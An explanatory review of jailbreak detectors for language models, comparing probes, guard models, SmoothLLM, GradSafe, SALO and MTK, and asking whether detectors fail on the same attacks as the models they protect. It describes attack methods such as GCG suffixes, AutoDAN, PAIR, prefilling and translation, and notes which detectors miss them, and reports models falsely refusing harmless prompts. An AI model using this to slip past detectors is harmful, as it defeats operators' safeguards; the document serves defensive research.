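# Independence of jailbreak detectors from the safety behaviour of the model they protect

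## What does it mean for a jailbreak detector to be independent of the model it protects?

A jailbreak detector screens the prompts people send to a large language model and blocks those that look like attempts to extract harmful material. It is needed because the model's own defences sometimes fail. A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives, including requests for bomb-making instructions. Developers therefore train it further to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which is called safety training.

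A model may refuse a harmless prompt because it contains an alarming word, which is called a false refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. A model may also answer a harmful request if someone puts it in a fictional scenario, translates it into Zulu, or adds a string of odd characters that works and was found by automated search. A prompt written to get such an answer is called a jailbreak. The protected model is the model that the detector is meant to defend against jailbreaks.

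Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak safeguards, explain that an attack succeeds only if the detector lets the prompt through and the model gives a harmful answer. So a detector that blocks only what the model would have refused anyway adds nothing to safety, however accurate it looks on its own. Safety engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) connects it with the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every layer has holes and harm gets through where the holes line up. A jailbreak detector's independence therefore depends on how far the prompts it misses are also ones the model would answer harmfully.

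### How a detector reaches a verdict

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (short pieces of text) and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that researchers usually study. At each layer every token has an activation, a list of some thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers. The one in *NeuroBreak* (2025) has a typical form:

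$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. After training on 3,600 examples, the probe classified 400 others with accuracy ranging from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

Other detectors don't use the protected model's internals. The most common kind is the guard model, a second language model that reads the prompt and classifies it as safe or unsafe. *GuardReasoner* (2025) lists the Llama Guard series, WildGuard and ShieldGemma among the open guard models.

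Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a prompt is blocked. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) starts from a false-positive budget, the share of harmless prompts that the operator is willing to block. For example, with 200 harmless prompts and a 5% budget, the threshold goes between their tenth- and eleventh-highest scores, so the detector blocks ten of them. If that threshold is 0.70 and 60 of 100 attacks score above it, the true-positive rate is 60%. A 1% budget allows only two harmless prompts above the threshold, which might then be 0.90, with perhaps 25 of the attacks above it.

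AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-attack. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means that attacks tend to score below non-attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks of a particular type at a strict threshold.

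### Intent, refusal and success

Researchers have used a jailbreak detector's score to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the protected model will refuse it, or whether the attack will work.

A prompt's harmful intent stays the same whichever model receives it, while refusal is a behaviour of a particular model. Even within one model, refusal and harmfulness can differ. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while activations a few formatting tokens later group mainly by whether the model refuses. The absence of a refusal also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. Zhao and colleagues follow common practice in counting refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would not count a rambling,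 useless answer as a refusal.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that a jailbreak's success also depends on the model, the rule the model uses to pick its next word, and the judge that labels the answer. They sent the same 100 harmful requests, each inside a jailbreak wrapper, to three open-weight chat models. Qwen gave harmful answers to 10, Llama to 27 and Mistral to 70. When a different judge relabelled Llama's answers, the number labelled harmful fell from 27 to 14.

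Those numbers limit how well any detector that doesn't use the protected model can predict whether an attack will succeed. Such a detector gives a prompt the same verdict whether it protects Qwen or Mistral, so it cannot be right about both when the outcomes differ. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, separated harmful from harmless prompts well in this experiment, but its AUROC for telling Llama's successful attacks from the failed ones was 0.507. It did somewhat better, 0.625, on 350 jailbreak prompts from a looser collection.

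Most published detection rates measure the share of jailbreak attempts detected. Tehabsim and colleagues state that their true-positive rates count attack prompts detected rather than harmful outputs prevented. If a detector catches 90% of jailbreak attempts, the model could in principle have refused every attempt it caught.

### Signal, origin and failure

People who call a detector independent may have any of three properties in mind, and they are easy to run together.

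Independence of signal means that the detector computes its verdict without reading anything from the protected model, such as its activations, gradients, output probabilities or trial answers. One can test for it by swapping the protected model and checking whether the verdicts change. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) gave the same 100 plainly worded harmful requests to safeguards around Vicuna-7B and then around Llama-2-7b-chat, two older open-weight models. Their guard model blocked 98 both times. A probe on an early layer of the protected model, retrained for each model, blocked 21 with Vicuna and 44 with Llama-2.

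Independence of origin depends on whether the detector and the protected model share a base model, similar training data or a written definition of harm. A guard model may share any of these even if it never uses the protected model's activations. This is plausible because guard models are typically open language models that developers have trained further on red-teaming data, meaning prompts collected from deliberate attempts to break a model, according to *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). If the guard and the protected model were both trained on data that contains no Zulu, both may handle Zulu prompts poorly.

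A deployer needs independence of failure, which means that the detector is no more likely to miss the prompts that the protected model answers harmfully than to miss other attacks. Some papers assume this. For example, Zhang and colleagues estimate how often an attack gets past both the model and the detector by multiplying the attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate, which is correct only if their failures are independent.

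A detector that uses a different signal from the model can still miss the same attacks. If it rarely flags anything, it will miss nearly all the attacks that the model misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a statistic that flags anomalous tokens without using a model, reasoning that if dissimilar mechanisms were enough, this one should differ most from everything else. It let through 793 of 800 attack prompts. The share of the 800 that drew a harmful answer from Vicuna was 73.5% without the statistic and 72.8% with it.

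That example is fairly weak because the statistic had no effect at its threshold, but Luo and colleagues provide a stronger one. They built a harmfulness score from Llama's attention patterns (the weights by which each token draws on the others), then built the same kind of score from Mistral and from Qwen. They tested how each score ranked the 27 wrapped prompts that had succeeded against Llama relative to the 73 that had failed. Llama's own score tended to rank the successes below the failures, with an AUROC of 0.220. The scores from Mistral and Qwen did too, with AUROCs of 0.292 and 0.172 and confidence intervals wholly below 0.5, even though correlations between the scores were only 0.42 to 0.54. A plausible explanation is that a wrapper that lowers the harmfulness score read from Llama also lowers the score read from any model with similar training, though the experiment does not establish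 the cause. The scores were also built by the same method, which made them much less independent in origin than in signal.

In a decades-old experiment by Knight and Leveson, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), programmers working separately wrote software to one specification, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports a similar result for gates that approve or block the actions of AI agents, such as a command that deletes a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed about 1.1% of those actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one such judge was paired with a set of hand-written text-matching rules, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected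 from unrelated errors. For jailbreak detectors, these figures serve only as a warning about similar judges, because no attacker was adapting to the gates in the study and agent actions are not jailbreak prompts.

A detector that relies on the protected model's activations can also catch jailbreaks that the model lets through. Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built from activations that track harmfulness, flagged every template-based jailbreak in their test that had succeeded against Llama-2. The model had answered those prompts even though its activations for them still grouped with those for harmful prompts.

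### From the model's own refusal to the bare text

By signal, the available designs run roughly as follows, from the most dependent to the least.

| Design | What it reads | Where it can disagree with the protected model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The answer, or a trial answer | Nowhere, unless the trial alters the prompt |
| Refusal-signal reader | Internal traces that normally precede a refusal | Where the trace is present and the model answers anyway, or the reverse |
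| Harm-signal reader | Activations that separate harmful from harmless requests | Where harm registers internally without producing a refusal, or a refusal comes without it |
| Reader of another model's internals | A second model's activations | Where the two models represent the prompt differently |
| Guard model | The prompt's text, through a classifier with its own training | Where that training drew a different boundary around harm |
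| Surface statistic or rule | Characters, tokens, fixed patterns | Almost anywhere, since it has no representation of harm |

Some detectors are hard to place in this order. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it belongs near the top or the middle depending on which model's probabilities it uses. A shared base model can also change the order, because a guard model built on the protected model's base may have more in common with the protected model than a probe on an unrelated model does.

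### The trade-off

A detector is faithful to the extent that its verdicts match what the protected model itself recognises as harmful or refuses. A faithful detector rarely blocks prompts that the model would have answered properly, but it can miss the same harmful prompts as the model. Suppose the model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts. A detector that matches its refusals perfectly blocks the same 80, so the other 20 still get through. A cruder detector that blocks only 60 of the 100 looks worse in a benchmark, but if those 60 include 15 of the 20 that the model misses, only five get through.

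Detectors that read a harm signal can inherit a milder form of this weakness. The probes in *Before the Last Token* (2026), which read the final token of the prompt, caught nearly all plainly worded harmful requests but missed a substantial fraction of the same requests inside jailbreak templates.

An independent detector can block jailbreaks that the model fails to refuse. False refusals are harder to correct, because passing a prompt to the model does not make the model answer it. The operator would have to let the detector's output override the refusal. In the usual setup, where either the detector or the model can stop a prompt, adding a detector cannot remove the model's false refusals and may add more.

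In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, an independent guard model that checked prompts and answers cut the success rate of automated-search attacks on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, but raised the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 8% to 26%. A probe on Vicuna's middle layer also left 26% of harmless prompts unanswered, and attacks still succeeded 73% of the time. A detector that reads the protected model can therefore still block harmless prompts that the model would have answered. The guard model's success also depended partly on the type of attack, since a second type, with a much smaller search budget, got past it 19% of the time. Independent detectors can also fail in domains they weren't designed for. Yang's hand-written rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in one such domain.

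There is still a serious case for reading the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss the rich evidence inside the model and need a separate run of a second model for every check. Zhao and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2 gives that objection some support. Latent Guard flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, while Llama Guard 3 flagged only 17.8%. For the template prompts that had jailbroken it, Latent Guard flagged 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 91.4%. Each detector must therefore have caught some successful jailbreaks that the other missed.

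## How do detectors read refusal from inside the protected model?

Signs of a refusal appear in a model's computation before the first word of the answer. Most internal detectors measure one of these signs and differ mainly in where they measure it. Earlier methods usually measured it at the end of the prompt or in the answer, while two methods from 2026 track it across many tokens or layers. All of them depend on the protected model reacting measurably to the prompt.

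### The refusal direction

The most direct reading uses the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes it at each layer $\ell$ from a set $R$ of prompts that the model refused and a set $N$ that it did not refuse:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{(\ell)}(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

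Here $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the activation at one token near the end of the prompt (the last token for Qwen3-8B, the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B). Many researchers use harmful and harmless prompts in place of refused and accepted ones, because a safety-trained model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests. However, the model can also accept a harmful prompt or refuse a harmless one.

A new prompt then gets a score from its projection onto the direction, or from the cosine of the angle between the two:

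$$s_{\text{proj}}(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot r}{\|r\|} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{cos}}(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot r}{\|h(x)\|\,\|r\|}$$

The projection grows with the size of the activation, while the cosine depends only on where it points.

The 2024 experiments also showed that this direction helps cause refusal. Removing it from the activations of chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A detector that projects activations onto the refusal direction therefore measures something close to the cause of refusal, so anything that weakens that cause is likely to lower the detector's score too.

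As a toy example, suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that refused prompts average (3, 4) and accepted ones (0, 0). The refusal direction is then (3, 4), which has length 5, so a prompt with activation $(a, b)$ has the projection $0.6a + 0.8b$. In this example, the model refuses when the projection exceeds 2.5, and the detector uses the same threshold.

| Prompt | Activation | Projection | Model | Detector |
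|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (3, 3) | 4.2 | Refuses | Blocks |
| The same request, reworded | (4, −1) | 1.6 | Answers | Passes |
| Harmless question with an alarming word | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.9 | Answers | Passes |

The rewording lowers the harmful request's score below the threshold, so both the model and the detector miss it. Lowering the detector's threshold to 1.5 would catch it, but would also block the harmless question. The activations still differ along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), where the reworded request scores 3.8 and the harmless question 1.7. A detector that used both directions could block the request and pass the question, but it would no longer measure refusal alone.

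Refusal in a real model depends on more than whether one number crosses a threshold, so a detector of this kind can also disagree with the model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, tested a version that reads the last token in a band of middle layers. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set made up largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The detector flagged 0.4% of attacks from GCG, the best-known automated search for adversarial suffixes, on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen2.5-7B. It did far worse than the models themselves, which had resisted 88.3% and 71.2% of GCG attacks respectively.

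It even missed most plainly worded harmful requests on Llama, flagging 13.3% of them, while the model resisted 96.9%. This may be largely because of the threshold. If the alarming-sounding questions in XSTest score high on refusal, a threshold that lets 90% of them through could also be higher than most harmful requests' scores. A version that averaged the activations over all tokens flagged every jailbreak but only 31.7% of the plain harmful requests. Its AUROC on XSTest was 0.49, so it was probably responding to the length or form of the prompt rather than to harm.

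A single direction may also not fully capture refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. The literature review in *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that families of directions can each control refusal. A score based on one direction could therefore miss a refusal represented mainly along another.

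### Trial answers and gradients

Some earlier detectors looked for refusal in the model's answers. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, observed that adversarial prompts are often brittle, so that changing a few characters breaks them. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. Used as a detector, it flags the prompt when most of the answers are refusals:

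$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{refused}(x_i) > \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th altered copy, and $\text{refused}$ is 1 if the answer contains a stock refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. The verdict depends entirely on the model's safety training, so if the model would answer the request even after the alterations have broken the attack, the vote lets the request through.

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, tested SmoothLLM on prompts that had all jailbroken the target model, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters altered. On Vicuna-13B, the version that swaps characters flagged 99.7% of GCG attacks. It flagged only 32.3% of attacks from AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak templates, and 16.7% of those from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. These rates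 are presumably lower because a fluent prompt keeps most of its meaning when a few characters change.

On Llama 2, the same version caught 92.7% of AutoDAN attacks but also flagged 57.8% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval test set and 90.7% of prompts from QNLI, a question-answering set. Llama 2 apparently refuses many harmless prompts once they contain enough typos. Robey and colleagues described the loss of normal performance as small, so the loss must vary a lot with the model, the test prompts and the settings.

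*Gradient Cuff* (2024) works with a refusal loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse. One can estimate such a loss by sampling $N$ answers to the prompt and counting refusals:

$$L(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of refusals}}{N}$$

Gradient Cuff first checks the value of the loss, which catches prompts that the model usually refuses. It then checks the size of the loss's gradient, meaning how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. This second check can in principle flag a prompt that the model usually answers, but only if the model would refuse a slightly changed version of it.

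In its original 2024 experiments, on Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B with six types of attack, the method outperformed existing defences. Later results are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four models and ten attack families, and its mean AUROC ranged from 0.432 on Llama-3 to 0.668 on Vicuna. They also report that it caught 90% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 with a 5% false positive rate, which is hard to reconcile with their AUROC of 0.570 for the same attack and model. The two tests used different harmless prompts, which most likely explains the discrepancy.

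Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, used gradients of another kind. They paired each prompt with a compliant reply and computed how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For harmful prompts, these gradients resembled one another on certain parameters, which they called safety-critical. With "Sure" as the reply, the calculation is roughly as follows:

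$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta\left[-\log p_\theta(\text{Sure} \mid x)\right] \qquad\qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \cos\left(g_j(x), \bar{g}_j\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $S$ is the set of safety-critical groups of parameters, and $\bar{g}_j$ is the average gradient for group $j$ over a few unsafe reference prompts. The score is high when the model shows the same resistance to answering "Sure" to the prompt as it does to the reference prompts. GradSafe thus uses the resistance to complying that comes from safety training, but doesn't require an actual refusal. In 2024, GradSafe applied to Llama-2 with no further training beat Llama Guard at detecting unsafe prompts in XSTest and in ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

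### Refusal words and output probabilities

*HiddenDetect* (2025) looks for refusal words in the middle of the computation. Its developers designed it for models that accept images as well as text. At each layer, it converts the activation of the last token into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, as if that layer were the final one. It then compares these scores with a refusal vector $v$, which represents words such as "Sorry":

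$$F_\ell(x) = \cos\left(W h_\ell(x),\, v\right)$$

$W$ is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into word scores. The detector combines $F_\ell$ over a chosen band of layers. On LLaVA-1.6, a model that accepts images, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. At the final layer, many harmful prompts had lower refusal scores than harmless ones, so a detector that used only that layer would have missed them.

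Zhang and colleagues found that HiddenDetect did well on image-based jailbreaks, with mean AUROCs of 0.928 on LLaVA and 0.878 on Qwen-VL. On text, its mean AUROC ranged from 0.895 on Vicuna to 0.584 on Llama-3. Against SAA, a family of attacks that combine a fixed template with an optimised suffix, its AUROC on Llama-3 was 0.088. Tehabsim and colleagues got 0.090 in a retest that drew on the same released attacks. At that level, any threshold that blocked many of the attacks would also block nearly all harmless traffic.

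Candogan and colleagues turned to the probabilities that the model assigns to the first words of its answer. When the prompt is harmless, one or two candidates for the next token usually take most of the probability. Under attack, they found, the probability spreads over more candidates. Their detector, called single-pass detection, takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the answer and records:

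$$H_{ij} = -\log p_{i,(j)}$$

Here $p_{i,(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$. The leading token's entry is about 0.05 when its probability is 0.95, and rises to about 0.92 if that probability falls to 0.40. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then uses the resulting 250 numbers to separate attacks from harmless prompts.

This detector learns how an attack changes the output probabilities, so it doesn't need to find a refusal. It therefore depends on the protected model's response, but much less on whether the model classifies the prompt as harmful. Among attacks that had already succeeded against Llama 2, it caught 99.8% of GCG attacks and all AutoDAN attacks. Its false-positive rates were 0.25% on AlpacaEval and zero on QNLI.

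The test favoured the detector in other ways, since the classifier had trained on successful attacks from the same families and neither set of harmless prompts was designed to sound dangerous. On Vicuna, the detector caught 79.3% of PAIR attacks and wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, whose interfaces gave only the five highest probabilities at each position, Candogan and colleagues used 25 positions instead of five. Detection rates were then 85% to 91%, with false-positive rates of 9.5% to 13.3%.

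### Following refusal across tokens

Hu and colleagues argue that the last token is a poor place to look for refusal. They ran a model on pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request. Copying activations at the harmful word often caused a refusal, as did copying middle-layer activations at the next token. The effect weakened over later tokens and recovered only partly at the last one. On Llama-3.2-3B, copying a three-layer block at the token after the harmful word caused refusal in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% for the last token.

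In a language model that processes text in one direction, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix added after a harmful request therefore cannot change the activations at the request. It can suppress the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but the earlier signal remains. Hu and colleagues call the pattern of refusal-related activations across tokens and layers the refusal trajectory.

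Their detector, SALO, stacks the activations from about ten middle layers at every token of the prompt. Small filters slide over this stack, each covering three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens. For each filter $f$, SALO keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the prompt:

$$v_f = \max_{\ell,\,t} \; \text{ReLU}\left(f * M\right)_{\ell,t} \qquad\qquad s = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot v + b)$$

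$M$ is the stack of activations, $*$ means sliding the filter over it, $\ell$ and $t$ index layers and tokens, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The formula leaves out some normalisation steps. Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, after removing known jailbreaks, and set the threshold to give 10% false positives on XSTest. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector flagged on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in that order. Its top row gives the percentage that the model resisted with no detector. In a prefilling attack, the attacker starts the model's answer with words of agreement.

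| | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.8 / 15.0 / 39.8 | 71.2 / 44.6 / 88.3 | 55.6 / 3.2 / 54.4 |
| GradSafe | 0 / 1.7 / 12.0 | 17.7 / 36.7 / 76.4 | 10.0 / 2.0 / 76.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 57.9 / 42.9 / 66.5 | 94.6 / 55.8 / 80.6 | 82.0 / 1.6 / 72.0 |
| Linear probe | 96.5 / 68.1 / 87.3 | 82.9 / 71.0 / 64.2 | 99.2 / 32.0 / 98.8 |
| SALO | 99.4 / 99.4 / 98.8 | 88.3 / 96.5 / 85.4 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 100 |

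The AutoDAN results for Mistral show that a refusal-based detector can fail almost completely when its model does. Mistral resisted 3.2% of the prompts and SmoothLLM flagged 1.6%, so at least 95% got past both. GradSafe flagged only 2.0%. GradSafe fails on prefilling attacks because, as Hu and colleagues also explain, once an attack has made "Sure" a natural reply, little resistance remains to show up in the gradient.

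SALO caught nearly all the AutoDAN attacks on Mistral, so evidence of harm was present in the model's activations even though it seldom refused. Most of SALO's advantage seems to come from keeping the strongest signal at any token, rather than from following a pattern across tokens and layers. When Hu and colleagues replaced the maximum over positions with an average, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to zero. When they replaced the wide filters with filters covering one layer and one token, detection of GCG fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%, and the other results barely changed.

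It is also unclear whether SALO detects refusal or only the protected model's recognition of harm, because its training labels mark harmful prompts rather than refused ones. Either way, SALO depends on the model understanding the prompt. Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss encoded requests, such as Base64 text, when the model fails to decode them.

They also tested SALO on 70 GCG attacks optimised against it. It flagged 84.3% of them, down from 98.6% for ordinary GCG attacks. Only one prompt both escaped detection and drew an answer they counted as harmful. It asked for a review of a product the reviewer had never used. SALO gave it a score of 0.06, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model's own lack of resistance to a morally grey request. A guard model with a stricter policy on deception might have blocked it.

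The 10% false-positive rate is high for a deployed system. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, where fewer harmless prompts sound dangerous, but they don't measure this.

### Following a prompt's neighbours across layers

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), reads only the last token, but at every layer. It compares the prompt with a bank of 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts and measures how near the harmless ones are at each layer, rather than measuring refusal directly. A quarter of the harmless references contain alarming words, so that the detector doesn't treat such words as a sign of attack.

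At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and takes the average rank of the $k = 10$ nearest harmless ones. Tehabsim and colleagues rewrite this average in a form that is easier to interpret:

$$r_\ell(x) = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of harmful references closer to the prompt than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. If the ten harmless neighbours are all closer than any harmful reference, they occupy ranks 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If four harmful references are closer than all ten, the average is 9.5. A model with 32 layers gives 32 averages, which form the prompt's trajectory. MTK trains an isolation forest, an anomaly detector, only on harmless trajectories and uses it to flag prompts with unusual ones.

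Zhang and colleagues use all the layers because a jailbreak may look harmful at some depths and harmless at others. In their account, it tends to start near the harmful references and drift towards the harmless ones as the wrapper takes effect, at a depth that varies with the model and the attack. They found that the deeper half of the layers gave better results than the shallower half, and that using all the layers worked best.

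In the main comparison, MTK's mean AUROC over ten attack families ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 across four models. It had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. On Llama-2, it caught 95% of GCG attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. When attacks were optimised against the detector in use, MTK caught 76% of them on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while HiddenDetect caught 4% and none. However, MTK missed more attacks when fewer false positives were allowed. In a GCG test, its detection rate fell from 93% at 5% false positives to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

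Tehabsim and colleagues retested MTK and three other internal detectors on twelve sets of attacks from MTK's release. They set the thresholds on real user prompts, which gave stricter thresholds than curated instructions did. The table gives the mean percentage of attacks caught with the false-positive rate capped at 5%, with the figure for a 1% cap in brackets.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
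|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 57.0 (12.5) | 74.2 (17.4) | 60.8 (16.0) | 55.4 (36.9) |
| Linear probe on one layer | 70.5 (36.3) | 68.3 (41.6) | 50.6 (28.6) | 40.3 (18.8) |
| GradSafe | 69.7 (22.0) | 64.6 (20.0) | 35.0 (17.8) | 41.0 (21.3) |
| HiddenDetect | 48.8 (7.9) | 8.5 (1.2) | 9.4 (0.8) | 52.9 (26.8) |

They caution against treating these figures as a ranking, because they had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama-2 and used a version of HiddenDetect adapted to text. The linear probe is still a useful comparison for MTK, since they trained it on the same 1,600 reference prompts. MTK did better on three of the four models at the 5% budget, but the probe did better on three of the four at 1%. If false alarms have to be rare, this test gives little reason to prefer a trajectory through all the layers to a well-chosen single layer.

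The retest also casts doubt on what MTK measures. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references among their nearest neighbours than harmless prompts did, and MTK caught between 0.2% and 11.4% of SAA attacks at the 5% budget. The isolation forest responds to anything unusual, so MTK can flag a prompt for being unusually close to the harmless references as well as for being close to the harmful ones. MTK therefore depends heavily on how the protected model represents text, but only indirectly on whether safety training taught the model to refuse it.

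### Access and cost

An operator's choice among these methods depends partly on how much of the protected model it can see.

| Method | Access to the protected model | Data needed in advance | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Activations | Refused and accepted prompts | One projection |
| SmoothLLM | Answers | None | Several full answers (ten in the test above) |
| Gradient Cuff | Answers to the prompt and to slightly altered inputs | Prompts for setting thresholds | Many sampled answers |
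| GradSafe | Weights and gradients | A few reference prompts | A forward and a backward pass |
| HiddenDetect | Activations and the output matrix | Refusal words and a choice of layers | One comparison per layer |
| Single-pass detection | Probabilities of the first answer tokens | Successful attacks and harmless prompts | A small classifier |
| SALO | Activations at every token in about ten layers | About 5,500 labelled prompts | A network of under 20 million parameters |
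| MTK | Last-token activations at every layer | 1,600 reference prompts | Distances to every reference at each layer |

Methods that use activations add little delay because they can share the pass the model already makes to begin its answer. Methods that generate repeated answers are far slower. In Candogan and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, SmoothLLM took almost 20 seconds per prompt, while single-pass detection took 0.23 seconds. Only the model's developer or someone running an open-weight model can see activations and gradients, though. A company that accesses a model through a commercial API can use SmoothLLM, or single-pass detection if the API returns token probabilities.

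## Does a model recognise harm that it fails to refuse?

SALO's results on Mistral suggest that a model's activations can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even when its answers don't. Researchers often describe this as the model recognising the harm, which means only that a classifier can find the difference in its activations. In the fullest account of how this happens, Zhao and colleagues argue that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, which are strongest at different tokens.

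### Two token positions

Chat software adds a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao and colleagues noticed that refusal depends partly on these tokens. When they left the tokens out, the refusal rate for plainly worded harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last formatting token.

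At each token position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful prompts the model had refused and, separately, of harmless prompts it had answered, which gave two cluster centres. They then took the prompts the model had got wrong (harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused) and checked which centre each group was closer to. For these prompts, harmfulness and refusal predict opposite clusters. Both groups mainly fell in the cluster that matched their harmfulness at the last instruction token, but in the cluster that matched the model's behaviour at the last formatting token. The researchers also tested several neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token sorted both groups by harm in all three models.

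They turned these distances into two scores, averaged over the model's $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{\ell}_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^{\ell}_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{\ell}_{\text{post}}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{refused}}\right) - \cos\left(h^{\ell}_{\text{post}}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{accepted}}\right)\right]$$

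Here $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the activation at the last instruction token, $h_{\text{post}}$ is the activation at the last formatting token, and each $\mu$ is a cluster centre. If the prompt has a cosine of 0.80 with the harmful centre and 0.65 with the harmless one at some layer, that layer adds 0.15 to the first sum. The scores only measure how close a prompt is to two sets of examples, though Zhao and colleagues call them the model's beliefs about harm and refusal.

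On Llama 2, harmless prompts that the model refused had clearly negative harm scores, while many harmful prompts that it answered had positive ones. A detector that reads harm can therefore be right where one that reads refusal is wrong:

| Prompt | Harm score | Refusal score | Refusal reader | Harm reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Positive | Positive | Blocks | Blocks |
| Harmless question that the model refuses | Negative | Positive | Blocks | Passes |
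| Jailbreak that lowers only the refusal signal | Positive | Negative | Passes | Blocks |
| Jailbreak that lowers both signals | Negative | Negative | Passes | Passes |

### Steering the two signals apart

To test whether the model uses the two signals differently, which the clusters alone don't show, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for each. They calculated the harmfulness direction by subtracting the harmless centre from the harmful one at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction in the same way at the last formatting token. On Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. For comparison, activations had an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 for refused instructions and −0.14 for accepted ones.

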